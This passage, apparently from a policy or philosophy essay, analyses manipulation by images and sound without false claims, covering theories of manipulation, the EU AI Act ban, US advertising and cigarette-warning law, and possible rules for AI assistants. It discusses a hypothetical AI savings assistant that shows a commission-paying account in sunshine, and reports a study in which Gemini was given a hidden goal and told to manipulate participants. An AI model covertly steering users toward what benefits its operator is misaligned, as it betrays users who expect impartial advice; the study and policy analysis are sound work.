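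A weak influence can still decide the matter for a few people, probably those who were close to undecided, since someone who clearly prefers account B is unlikely to give it up for a photograph. This makes the complaint about autonomy less serious for the savings page, because a person torn between two accounts has no settled choice to override. It is more serious for a loan, because people who hesitate to borrow may have very good reasons, and a photograph can tip them into debt without addressing those reasons.

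Critics of advertising can also be too quick to find manipulation. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller condemned some sales practices as manipulative, Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we shouldn't assume that people who choose differently from us must be victims of manipulation. Some users open account A because they want it, and an inspector couldn't identify them from their choices alone.

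### Beliefs that come from a sunset

Paul Biegler and Patrick Vargas make a more specific argument about television advertisements for prescription drugs in *Ban the sunset?*. They argue that pairing a drug with pleasant images, such as a sunset, can lead viewers to believe the drug is safe and effective. A sunset would do this just as well for a dangerous drug, so pairing is an unreliable way to form beliefs about safety. The resulting beliefs are unjustified, even if they are true. Since people need justified beliefs about a medicine to make an autonomous choice about it, the sunset makes their choice less autonomous.

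The flu-drug experiment shows the kind of unreliability they have in mind, because unrelated images affected people's ratings of the safety and effectiveness of a drug that didn't exist.

This argument is useful to anyone worried about AI systems because it doesn't require a false statement, a false belief or an intention. A belief that comes from an irrelevant picture is equally unjustified whether a designer or an automated system chose the picture.

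The psychological premise is less secure, however, because the flu-drug ratings may partly have measured warmth and not belief.

Tekin's commentary, *Will I be pretty, will I be rich?*, accepts the worry about images and extends it to words. One advertisement Tekin discusses, for the antidepressant Pristiq, shows a woman listing symptoms such as sadness and trouble concentrating while a wind-up doll keeps running down. By the end she is hugging her children in a park. A voice reads the side effects quickly, and nothing on the screen illustrates them.

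Tekin thinks the advertisement's list of symptoms could mislead viewers through the Barnum effect, people's tendency to recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone. Viewers who see too much of themselves in the list may form unjustified beliefs about how well the drug works. The advertisement also presents depression as a set of symptoms that a drug alone can relieve, although combining medication with talk therapy gives the best results.

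Tekin offers this point in support of Biegler and Vargas, but it makes their argument harder to use against pictures in particular. If an accurate list of symptoms can also produce unjustified beliefs, a rule against unreliable ways of forming beliefs would cover much truthful text.

The premise about autonomy is also questionable. People often form beliefs unreliably, for instance by trusting whoever sounds most confident. We may think them careless, but we don't usually conclude that their choices aren't their own. Biegler and Vargas can reply that medicines are a special case because patients are supposed to give informed consent to them. That is a good reply for medicines, but it is weaker when applied to savings accounts.

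The argument has a larger gap when the photograph changes only how much the user likes account A. A user who likes the account more, but believes nothing new about it, has no unjustified belief. The user's beliefs about the interest and the fees come from accurate text, which is a reliable source. By Biegler and Vargas's standard, this user's choice is as autonomous as it would have been without the photograph.

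One could try to repair the argument by asking whether the liking is reliable. If someone likes a café because its coffee has always been good, their liking depends on the quality of the coffee. The user's liking for account A depends only on the weather in a photograph. This test works reasonably well for things people want for a purpose, because a savings account can be better or worse at earning interest regardless of how anyone feels about it. The test doesn't work for matters of taste. Someone who comes to like a perfume because of its advertisement hasn't made a mistake, since there may be nothing more to a good perfume than that people enjoy it.

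Even for savings accounts, the repaired argument is now about a mismatch between the user's desires and their reasons, rather than about beliefs. Noggle made the same complaint about Skinner and the door, so the repaired argument has the same problem when two accounts are equally good.

The table applies each theory to a user who believes nothing false and opens account A partly because of the photograph.

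| Theory | Is the savings page manipulative? | What the verdict turns on | Can a system without clear intentions manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (Goodin) | No | Whether anyone deceives the user | Only if it can deceive |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Probably | Hiddenness: whether the user could easily notice the photograph's effect | No, but the company using it can |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes, if the user wants A against their own judgement or neglects the terms | Relevance, and the designer's intention | Probably not |
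| Trickery against self-interest (Barnhill) | Yes, if A is likely to be the worse account | Effect on the user's interests | Unclear |
| Mistake Account (Noggle, 2025) | Yes, if liking or choosing A is a mistake | Effect: whether the user makes a mistake | Probably |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin, Renzo) | Yes, if the sunshine deliberately follows the commission | Relevance and intention | No, on a literal reading |
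| Carelessness (Klenk) | Yes | Whether anyone cared if the method revealed reasons | Yes, if it can have aims |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | Whether choosing B has a cost | Possibly, but not by means of a photograph |
| Cluster concept (Cohen) | To some degree, and not necessarily wrong | How many typical features are present | Yes, to a lesser degree |

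## How does the law treat persuasion that makes no claim?

Lawmakers have had to write rules about manipulation while philosophers still disagree about what it is. Some rules prohibit misleading claims, others prohibit particular techniques, and others apply only if the influence does serious harm. The European Union's AI Act is the law that deals most directly with AI systems' use of pictures and sound, and its ban on manipulation depends on both the technique and the harm.

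### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's executive explains how it interprets the ban in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. On the Commission's reading, all four of these conditions must hold:

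- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

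The savings assistant clearly meets the first condition, but the second is harder to judge. The Commission proposed banning only subliminal techniques, but the European Parliament pressed for a wider ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques and covers systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it.

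The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include pictures that flash past too quickly to register, sounds masked by other sounds, and images hidden inside other images. They also include misdirection, or drawing attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. The picture of the sunlit family is in plain view, but it could misdirect users if it drew their eyes away from a withdrawal penalty.

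The ban on purposefully manipulative techniques is more relevant to pictures in plain view. One example from the Commission is a system that uses "background audio or images that lead to mood alterations", such as increased anxiety, and so influences users to the point of significant harm. The ban can apply even if people notice the influence, provided they may be unable to control or resist it. That fits the evidence that people only partly control the effects of pairing, though the evidence doesn't show that people can't resist a photograph on a savings page.

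The system may also have learned the technique by itself, from its training data or human feedback. So the automated version of the savings page could meet this condition even though nobody planned the layout. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions against any likely significant harm.

### How much distortion, and how much harm?

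The third condition requires a substantial effect on behaviour. Regulators normally consider the technique's effect on an average person in the group, though they can look at particular individuals if the manipulation is personalised. Even a photograph that changes only one decision in two hundred might meet this condition, because the Commission borrows its test from consumer law, where regulators don't have to prove that a practice sways any particular percentage of people.

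The Commission also sets a high standard for an informed decision, which is that people should understand their options and, among other things, how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Most users of the savings page would not know that the company chose the photograph because it wins customers. But they would know the interest rates and fees, so it would be hard to show that the photograph had substantially reduced their ability to choose.

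The fourth condition, significant harm, is the clearest obstacle. The harm can be financial, physical or psychological, and the Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. A user who puts $10,000 into the worse account, account A, loses $50 in the first year. If the photograph led 5,000 such users to choose that account, they would together lose $250,000 that year.

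That total doesn't solve the problem, because the Commission says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. A loss of $50 probably isn't, and a user who notices the better rate can usually move the money. If the two accounts are equally good, the user loses no money. The savings page would therefore probably escape the ban even if a regulator were convinced it was manipulative.

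A similar page for a ruinous loan might be prohibited. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that hides signals in advertisements to push people towards significantly harmful financial decisions. Another provision, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are especially vulnerable because of age, disability or social or economic circumstances. It could cover a system that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble.

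The Commission also thinks that the harm condition would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of giving up is temporary and the health benefit is large. A music service could infer listeners' emotions and choose songs to match, as long as it doesn't play them too many depressing ones. The Act therefore doesn't ban influencing people's moods as such.

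The Commission treats advertising similarly. It says that advertisements which use AI to personalise content around users' preferences "are not inherently manipulative", as long as they don't use the banned techniques in harmful ways. A system counts as manipulative if it secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. An assistant that learned which photograph makes each user open account A would fall between these two cases.

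Lawyers have criticised the harm test. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls the notion of significant harm ambiguous. But some threshold is understandable, because without one a company could risk a fine of 7% of its turnover over the colour of a button. The Commission says that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so large.

### Other European rules

Ordinary consumer law is more likely to cover the savings page, because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that could lead consumers to make a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission notes that the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the decision. The court has also accepted that the "average consumer"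 may have cognitive biases.

A regulator would still have to show that the page was unfair. The hidden commission would probably be easier to challenge than the sunny photograph, since the commission is a definite fact that users would want to know. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans "dark patterns", designs that mislead or coerce people into doing things they may not intend. That rule applies only to online platforms, and a pleasant photograph that leaves both buttons equally easy to press is a weak example of one.

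The strictest European rule on persuasive techniques applies to broadcasting and video. Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits commercial communications that use subliminal techniques, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains. Unlike the AI Act, the directive bans them without requiring significant harm.

The law is therefore strictest about hidden pairings, which have the least evidence that they work. There is still a good argument for the ban, because people can't object to an image they never see, and honest advertisers have no need to hide one. But the ban doesn't cover images that every user can see, such as the sunlit family.

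The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes two further changes that followed on 2 December.

One is a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It protects the person pictured rather than the viewer, but it shows that lawmakers can ban an image without finding a false claim in it. The other requires providers of older generative AI systems to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. On the savings page, such a mark could show that AI made the photograph, but not that account A got the photograph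 because of a commission.

### Implied claims in American advertising

In the United States, the FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it gives reasonable consumers, not just by its literal words, so it could object to the laser printer in the bird's nest although the text never mentioned the environment. The impression still has to mislead people about something that matters to their choice. If users take the sunlit family to mean that account A is safer, the FTC could treat that as an implied claim and check whether it is true, but it has no claim to check if they simply like the account more.

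The FTC can also act against unfair practices that deceive nobody. But it must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which the benefits don't outweigh. The savings page probably wouldn't count as unfair under this test, for much the same reason that it escapes the AI Act, although the FTC can treat a small harm to many people as substantial.

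Rules for prescription drug advertising address pictures and music more specifically. Television advertisements must include a "major statement" of the drug's main risks, and since 2007 the law has required it to be "clear, conspicuous, and neutral", according to the American Council on Science and Health's *From Snake Oil to Social Media*. The advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International (2020) quotes 2009 draft guidance in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended presenting risks "without distraction". The agency suggested that background music, visuals and on-screen text could interfere with comprehension.

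The present regulation makes this a requirement by barring advertisements from including audio or visual elements likely to interfere with comprehension of the major statement. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which opposes the rule, objects that whether something interferes is subjective. Researchers could partly answer this objection by testing how many of the risks viewers remember with and without the music.

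The regulation treats a picture as a possible distraction, which is a narrower concern than persuasion. A sunset could make viewers like a drug without making them miss any side effects. A rule modelled on this one would cover the savings page's piano only if it stopped users from taking in the fees.

The FDA has become more active since 2025, sending more than 100 letters alleging that drug promotions were false or misleading (Latham & Watkins, *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising*). It also plans to stop advertisers from giving only the main risks and referring viewers elsewhere for the rest. Experts told Eglovitch (*Experts*, 2026) that this could make advertisements hard to understand and effectively ban them, because airtime is so expensive.

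A longer list of risks might not counteract the pictures. In the flu-drug experiment, everyone heard about the same side effects, and the images still changed how people rated the drug. An August petition from the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) describes a proposed power to act against drug advertisements that lack "fair balance" and create a misleading impression, such as by suggesting benefits that the evidence doesn't support. This power could cover more implied claims, but regulators would still have to identify something misleading.

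### The proposal to regulate the sunset

In *Ban the Sunset?*, Biegler and Vargas (2013) argue that the FDA focuses too heavily on the explicit claims in drug advertisements, which they call "propositional content", and overlooks much of what makes the advertisements persuasive. They consider the agency's guidelines deficient because they don't account for evaluative conditioning.

Despite its title, *Ban the Sunset?* calls only for more research and debate on whether advertisers should be allowed to use evaluative conditioning and other forms of non-propositional persuasion. Biegler made a similar case for general readers in The Conversation, in *Why advertisers use pictures to sell pharmaceuticals and shouldn't*. Australia's advertising code forbids advertisements for over-the-counter medicines to say that a drug always works or has no side effects, but most of these advertisements consist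 mainly of pictures that make no claim about the drug.

A regulator who accepted the argument would have to decide which pictures to allow instead, and the obvious choice is neutral ones, such as a plain photograph of the box. The evidence is weakest for replacing pleasant images with neutral ones, because the flu-drug experiment found no significant difference between the two.

The First Amendment is another obstacle in the US, because it protects advertising, though less strongly than other speech. Under the *Central Hudson* test, a government that restricts truthful advertising must show that it has a substantial interest and that its rule is narrowly tailored and directly advances that interest. A ban on sunset images in advertisements would probably need better evidence than anyone has yet produced.

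### Can a frightening picture be factual?

Governments also use pictures to persuade, and in the long dispute over cigarette warnings, American courts have had to decide when a picture counts as information. In 2009 Congress ordered cigarette makers to print nine new warnings with colour pictures, which would cover the top half of the front and back of each packet.

The legal question was which constitutional test applied to the pictures. Under the more lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, the government can require a disclosure in advertising if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", serves a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome. If the pictures weren't purely factual, the government would have to meet a stricter test.

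The FDA's first set of pictures for cigarette warnings included a dead body and a crying woman. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck them down. It held that viewers could misinterpret the pictures and that the FDA had chosen them mainly to provoke emotion. It therefore applied a stricter test and found no evidence that the pictures would directly reduce smoking. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, took a different view that year when it upheld most of the law that required the pictures. It reasoned that facts can upset people, and even overwhelm their reason, without becoming opinions.

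The FDA tried again in 2020. It hired a medical illustrator to draw realistic pictures of diseases and said the warnings were meant to improve public understanding, not to reduce smoking. A Texas judge still rejected the warnings because people could interpret the pictures in different ways. For example, a picture about heart disease might suggest that open-heart surgery is the usual treatment.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that decision. In *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Smith (2024) wrote that "factual" information is roughly information that someone could show to be false, together with fair inferences from it. This is close to asking whether someone could sensibly reply "That's not true!" The warnings met this standard because each picture illustrated a medical statement printed beside it, and a reasonable viewer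 would read the two together. The emotions the warnings caused did not affect whether they were true.

Smith's reasoning works well for a picture of a diseased lung but helps little with the sunlit family. If viewers interpret a picture in light of the words beside it, the family adds nothing false to the accurate interest rate it appears with. The court asked whether a picture can stir emotion and still be factual, and didn't have to consider whether emotional influence is a problem when a picture conveys no fact.

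Despite the decision, the new warnings did not go onto cigarette packets. A judge in Georgia cancelled the FDA's rule in 2025 because the agency hadn't disclosed important data to the public, and the government appealed. The Texas judge separately postponed the rule, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement on 18 August 2026. Judge Willett's opinion in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) said the FDA had probably exceeded its powers by requiring eleven warnings when Congress had listed nine. Neither order overturns the ruling that the pictures are factual, because the Georgia order rests on a procedural mistake and the Texas order on the limits of the FDA's powers.

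These cases suggest that American law makes it much easier to require a disclosure than to ban a picture. A rule requiring the savings assistant to disclose its commission would probably pass the lenient test, because the commission is a plain and undisputed fact. A rule against the sunlit photograph would restrict speech, so the government would have to justify it under the stricter test.

### Claim, technique or harm

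The table shows what each of the main rules regulates and how it would probably apply to the savings page, assuming every stated term is accurate.

| Rule | What it regulates | Would it cover the sunlit photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Technique and harm | Probably not, because the harm is too small |
| Audiovisual Media Services Directive, Article 9 | Technique | No, because users can see the photograph |
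| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading claims and aggressive techniques | Possibly, especially if the page hides the commission |
| FTC rule on deception | Claims, including implied ones | Only if users take it to show something false |
| FTC rule on unfairness | Harm | Probably not |
| FDA rules for drug advertisements | Claims, and techniques that interfere with the risk statement | No, but a similar rule could apply if it distracted users from the fees |

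Most of these rules don't cover a visible picture that appears beside true statements and costs each person little or no money. This may be partly deliberate, since almost all advertising fits that description. But the rules mostly don't distinguish between an advertisement and an adviser. They depend on the technique and the amount of money lost, neither of which reflects whether the user asked for an impartial comparison.

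The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a more general protection. *Manipulation* (2025) defends a right not to be manipulated, and Sunstein had earlier compared some manipulation to theft. Sunstein recognises that a general legal right could be vague and cover too much, and has suggested that lawmakers start by prohibiting particular practices. For the savings page, lawmakers could define "arranging a comparison to favour whichever product pays a hidden commission" much more easily than "using a photograph that is too pleasant".

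## Should the rule concern honesty, manipulation or disclosure?

A law against favouring whichever product pays a hidden commission would catch the savings page. But someone writing general rules for AI assistants also has to think about songs, tones of voice and pictures that earn nobody a commission. There are five main options:

- Keep honesty to stated and implied claims, and add nothing (the claims-only rule).
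- Widen honesty to cover any influence meant to distort people's judgement (the wide honesty rule).
- Keep honesty narrow and add a separate norm against manipulation (the manipulation rule).
- Require the system to disclose the influence and its purpose (the disclosure rule).
- Judge influence by its measured effects or the harm it does (the effects rule).

A developer could combine several of these, but they fail in different places, so it helps to look at each one alone first.

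### Honesty about claims and nothing else

Evans and colleagues come closest to the claims-only rule. They would like AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes being clear and not using true statements to mislead. But they recommend setting standards only for false statements, because vague standards leave developers unsure what is required and make violations hard to recognise or judge fairly. They call this a good first step and don't say that no other rule is needed. That part of the claims-only position is therefore a reconstruction, though anyone who thinks advertising has little power over people has a reason to accept it.

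Even a claims-only rule can apply to some pictures, because users can ask about them. Evans and colleagues suggest that a suspicious user could ask "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" or whether a day of independent research would change their mind. A user of the savings page could ask the same about the photograph. If the assistant truthfully answers that account A pays a commission and that sunny pictures win customers, the user learns why the photograph is there. If it denies this, it has made a false claim, which the rule covers.

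But the user has to suspect something before asking, and someone who merely feels warmer towards account A has no particular reason to. The answer may also be hard to check, since outsiders have only indirect evidence of whether what a system says about itself is true. An assistant whose layout was developed through thousands of trials might truthfully reply that it doesn't know why it paired account A with sunshine.

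Evans and colleagues propose getting around this by asking whether a firm of independent auditors would call the conversation misleading. The answer can be checked if the firm has published enough earlier judgements. But to judge the savings page, the auditors would need a standard for what counts as a slanted picture, which the claims-only rule leaves out.

A defender of the rule can still argue that the effect is small. If a photograph sways one user in two hundred, a developer may have more important problems. This is a fair reply for a single page, but it is weaker for an assistant that uses the same method every time a user brings it a choice.

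### Honesty as undistorted judgement

The wide honesty rule is also a reconstruction. Christian Miller's account of honesty comes close, but it concerns distorting facts rather than changing what people like. The rule's main attraction is that it closes a loophole. People consult an assistant to get an accurate picture of their options. Without the rule, a company that can't have the assistant say account A is better could have it show A in the sun instead and win some of the same customers.

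A rule against manipulation would be harder to enforce accurately. To take made-up numbers, suppose an inspector reviews 1,000 comparison pages, 50 of which use pictures to distort users' judgement. The inspector recognises 80% of these, or 40 pages, but also wrongly objects to 10% of the other 950, or 95 pages. Only 40 of the 135 objections, about 30%, are right. An inspector checking quoted fees would make far fewer mistakes.

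An inspector could treat such objections as a reason to look more closely rather than as grounds for a fine. That would reduce the damage from mistakes, but someone would still have to decide the difficult cases. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge AI truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda. An official has far more room for such abuse when deciding which moods distort voters' judgement than when deciding whether a fee is $5 or $10.

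Supporters of the wide rule can limit it to influence intended to distort judgement. This exempts accidents, but it also exempts the automated version of the savings page, which nobody planned. Without the intent requirement, the rule covers that page along with almost everything pleasant that an assistant might show or play.

### A separate rule against manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) treat manipulation as its own category, with deception as a special case. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. In their view, manipulation always does "process harm" because it doesn't respect people's ability to decide for themselves, but it does "outcome harm" only if it works and leaves the person worse off.

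Sunstein's *Epilogue* (2025) also supports a separate norm. It describes some of the worst manipulation as hidden influence that compromises people's ability to make reflective choices. OpenAI's rules come fairly close to this, since the ban on targeted political manipulation is separate from the rule on lying.

The best reason to have two rules is that one can be stricter than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the objection to it, and Marcia Baron defends roughly this view. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a bomb is probably right to do so, although an honest argument would have been better if it had worked. A playwright who plays on an audience's emotions has done nothing wrong in the first place.

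A rule against manipulation has to allow both kinds of exception, so it needs much more flexibility than a rule against telling users false things. If a developer treats sunny photographs and false interest rates alike as matters of "honesty", it could easily apply the flexibility that photographs require to the interest rates as well.

The obvious objection is that philosophers can't agree on what manipulation is. Sunstein's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, is that a legal right can use an approximate definition if it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. But an approximate definition can miss persuasion without assertion altogether. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics:

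- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

These were sensible choices for a text conversation, but none of them would cover a picture of a sunlit family. A checker who used only the list might also object to a smoking warning, because it appeals to fear.

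A developer could add an item about pictures and sound to the list, such as "making an option look or sound more pleasant because it pays more". An inspector could check for this by comparing layouts with commission records. Each new item would be about as precise as a rule on false statements, but the list would always be incomplete.

### Disclose the influence and its purpose

If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue, telling people about the influence should end the manipulation. Their theory therefore fits the disclosure rule well. Under OpenAI's rule on covertly pursued goals, disclosure and consent are also a remedy. Some writers on technology want companies to reveal the aims and methods of systems that adapt to users.

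Disclosure restricts very little. The operator can keep the photograph, the user can enjoy it, and an inspector only has to check that the notice is there. Disclosure could also fill a gap in OpenAI's reasoning about operators. OpenAI gives them a lot of freedom partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will do worse in an open market. Users can't switch to a competitor over an influence they don't notice, but they might if the operator had to describe it.

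But people don't always use what a disclosure tells them. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure failed or made things worse. People gave biased advice too much weight, felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, or recognised the manipulation and behaved as before. For example, if a human adviser says she earns a commission on account A, choosing B can feel like taking money from her or accusing her of dishonesty. An AI system may cause less of this pressure, but users might still not discount the photograph.

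A broad duty to disclose would also produce a lot of notices. Evans and colleagues similarly worry that AI systems might surround every statement with caveats, which people would ignore as they ignore terms of service. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried an early version of their warning interface. The participants rarely used a side panel that listed every manipulative tactic, and some found it overwhelming, but they did use short tags attached to the messages.

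For the savings page, this suggests one line beside the photograph, such as "We earn a commission on account A and chose this picture because it wins customers." Even if the line had no effect on users, an operator that had to print it might prefer to change the picture.

### Judge by effects

Tarsney's definition of manipulation is close to the effects rule, because it covers AI content that leads people away from choices they would endorse after careful thought. The EU's AI Act is also close, but its ban applies only if a prohibited technique is used as well. The effects rule is attractive because it targets what users have most reason to care about. It excludes pictures that influence nobody, and it covers automated pages as well as those somebody planned.

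Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show why effects alone are a poor guide to what a system is doing. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a riskier one. Some then read cards that favoured one fund. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one.

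The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and the other not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Compared with the cards, both versions got more people to switch to the fund they promoted, and more people to stake a small bonus on their final choice. The two versions did not differ significantly on either measure.

A regulator who saw only those results couldn't have known which version had been instructed to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because some people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments. The public policy studies had a similar result. About 30% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, compared with 9% when they hadn't, but the two versions changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally.

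Effects also vary by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company would need to repeat its tests in each market. A company also can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment to find out whether its product is harmful, so it would have to look for small effects and guess whether they could grow into large ones.

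Supporters of the effects rule can answer that companies should measure both effects and tactics, as Akbulut and colleagues do. That is good advice, but it requires defining a manipulative tactic, which raises the main difficulty with the manipulation rule again. The effects rule would also permit the sunny photograph if it steered users to the better account, though people can object to being manipulated for their own good.

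### Four harmless cases

A good rule should also leave harmless influence alone. Four cases can test this. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet frightens smokers who already know the risks. The music in a thriller makes the audience suspect the wrong character. An assistant speaks gently to someone whose mother has just died. An applicant wears a good suit to an interview. The table applies each rule literally, with no exceptions added.

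| Rule | Smoking warning | Film music | Gentle tone | Interview suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims only | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Wide honesty | Allows, if the fear matches the danger | Forbids | Allows, if the tone isn't meant to change a judgement | Probably forbids |
| Manipulation, if this covers all non-rational influence | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Disclosure | Requires a notice that tells smokers little | Requires a notice that spoils the film | Requires a notice that could hurt the user | Requires a silly announcement |
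| Effects or harm | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows, unless the panel hires a worse candidate |

The claims-only rule and the effects rule handle these cases well because neither depends on how an influence works. The other three rules need exceptions, and no single exception covers all four cases because each is acceptable for a different reason. The smoker's fear fits the danger. The thriller's audience chose to watch it. The gentle tone is meant to help the listener, and everyone expects job applicants to dress up.

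The operator of the savings page could also try to use these exceptions, by saying that everyone expects banks to use cheerful pictures or that a pleasant page makes a dull task easier. The exception for what people expect is especially risky, because companies can change what people expect. If every assistant used sunny pictures for the products it earns money from, users would soon expect that too, and the exception would cover the practice the rule was meant to stop.

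The first of two ways to deal with this is to narrow the definition of manipulation. Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, objects to persuasive advertising because it manipulates people "without their knowledge and for no good reason". Both conditions help exempt the smoking warning, since smokers can see what the picture is for and there is an excellent reason for it. But "no good reason" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies the rule.

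The other way is to limit the rule to assistants that give advice in their own voice, which would exclude cigarette packets, films and job applicants. The rule would still cover the gentle tone, but it is easier to tell which uses of it are acceptable in that setting. An assistant that speaks softly to a grieving user is being kind, but if it describes an expensive funeral plan in the same soft voice and the cheap one flatly, it is using the user's grief to sell the expensive plan.

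Under such a limit, the rule does not cover posters or songs that an AI system makes for other people. Whether this is a serious loss depends on who is responsible for commissioned content.

### Who persuades when someone orders a song?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a campaign song for a candidate for mayor. The campaign is trying to persuade the voters who hear it, much as a politician persuades people with a speech somebody else wrote. The assistant isn't trying to persuade the user, who already supports the candidate.

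However, the assistant chose the melody, and the campaign may not know why it works. For false statements, Evans and colleagues would hold either the developer or the "principal", the person who instructs the system, responsible, depending mainly on who caused the failure. The same division makes sense for music. The campaign should be responsible for requesting a rousing tune, but if the assistant adds a low siren behind the rival's name without being asked, the developer bears some responsibility.

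Acting on someone else's instructions doesn't excuse everything. A ghostwriter who knowingly drafts a blackmail letter shares the blame for it, even though another person signs and sends it. Claims made in a song also still count as claims, so a chorus that falsely accuses a rival of taking bribes spreads a falsehood.

The audience's knowledge of the genre matters because it changes what they are entitled to expect. Noticing that a tune has been paired with a candidate doesn't seem to stop the pairing from working, and people who know they are hearing a campaign song may still find themselves humming it. But they know whose side the song is on, and nobody promised them a fair comparison of the candidates. A user who asked an assistant for that comparison would have grounds to complain if the same tune played under one of the names.

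People's knowledge of a genre can also be incomplete. They know that campaign songs are one-sided, but a voter may not know that a campaign built one around messages she sent about her father's death. Young children may not recognise an advertisement at all. The argument from genre is much weaker in these cases, because the audience doesn't know the fact it would most want to know.

The assistant may not have enough information either. OpenAI points out that an assistant working inside another company's software can't tell whether there is a separate user, or how its output relates to what that person sees. If it is asked for "warm wording and a sunny picture for account A", it can't tell whether the result will go on a poster or into a supposedly neutral comparison. The operator does know, so it should bear most of the duty to keep advertising separate from advice.

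Sometimes the client and the audience are the same person. A user might ask for a rousing song to get herself out for a run, hoping it will change her mood when good reasons have failed. The song appeals to reason no more than the one for the mayor's campaign does, but it's hard to see who could object to it.

### Fit, acceptance and benefit

The runner's song suggests that what matters is whether people accept the way something influences them. The philosopher Aylsworth defends a similar view about advertising, that an advertiser may manipulate someone's desires if that person accepts, or would accept, the process that produced them. Aylsworth thinks the usual objection to manipulative advertising "proves too much", because it would condemn these permissible cases along with the bad ones.

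Asking whether an influence would survive being explained can mean two things. The first is whether it would still work. The legal theorist Alan Strudler describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that succeeds only because the person is unaware of it. By this test, an influence passes if it keeps working after someone explains it. Pairing could therefore pass because warnings don't reliably weaken it. That is a strange result, since the test would favour influences that are harder to resist.

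A better test is whether people would still accept the influence once they understood it. Most people would accept the film music and the gentle tone. Many would probably object to an assistant that showed account A in sunshine because A pays a commission. Researchers could test this by explaining the page to people and asking whether they would rather have plain text. They should ask people who haven't used the page, since those who have may approve of it partly because it made them like account A.

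Acceptance is an imperfect test, since people often accept terms without thinking and a majority can accept something that a minority reasonably resents. But it explains several of the harmless cases with one idea instead of separate exceptions.

Another test is whether the emotion fits the facts. Fear suits a disease that kills people, and guilt suits someone who has broken a promise. This test is good at identifying a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for going to bed. It is less useful for pleasant moods, because no particular feeling fits an interest rate of 3.5%. The sunshine on the savings page is unrelated to the facts about account A, so it doesn't conflict with them.

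The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related condition, proposed by the political theorist Keith Dowding, that persuaders in a democracy shouldn't appeal to emotions they don't share or to reasons they don't accept. This works well for politicians. But an AI system may have no emotions to share, in which case the condition would forbid it to comfort anyone. For AI systems, it is better to ask whether the emotion they appeal to suits the user's situation.

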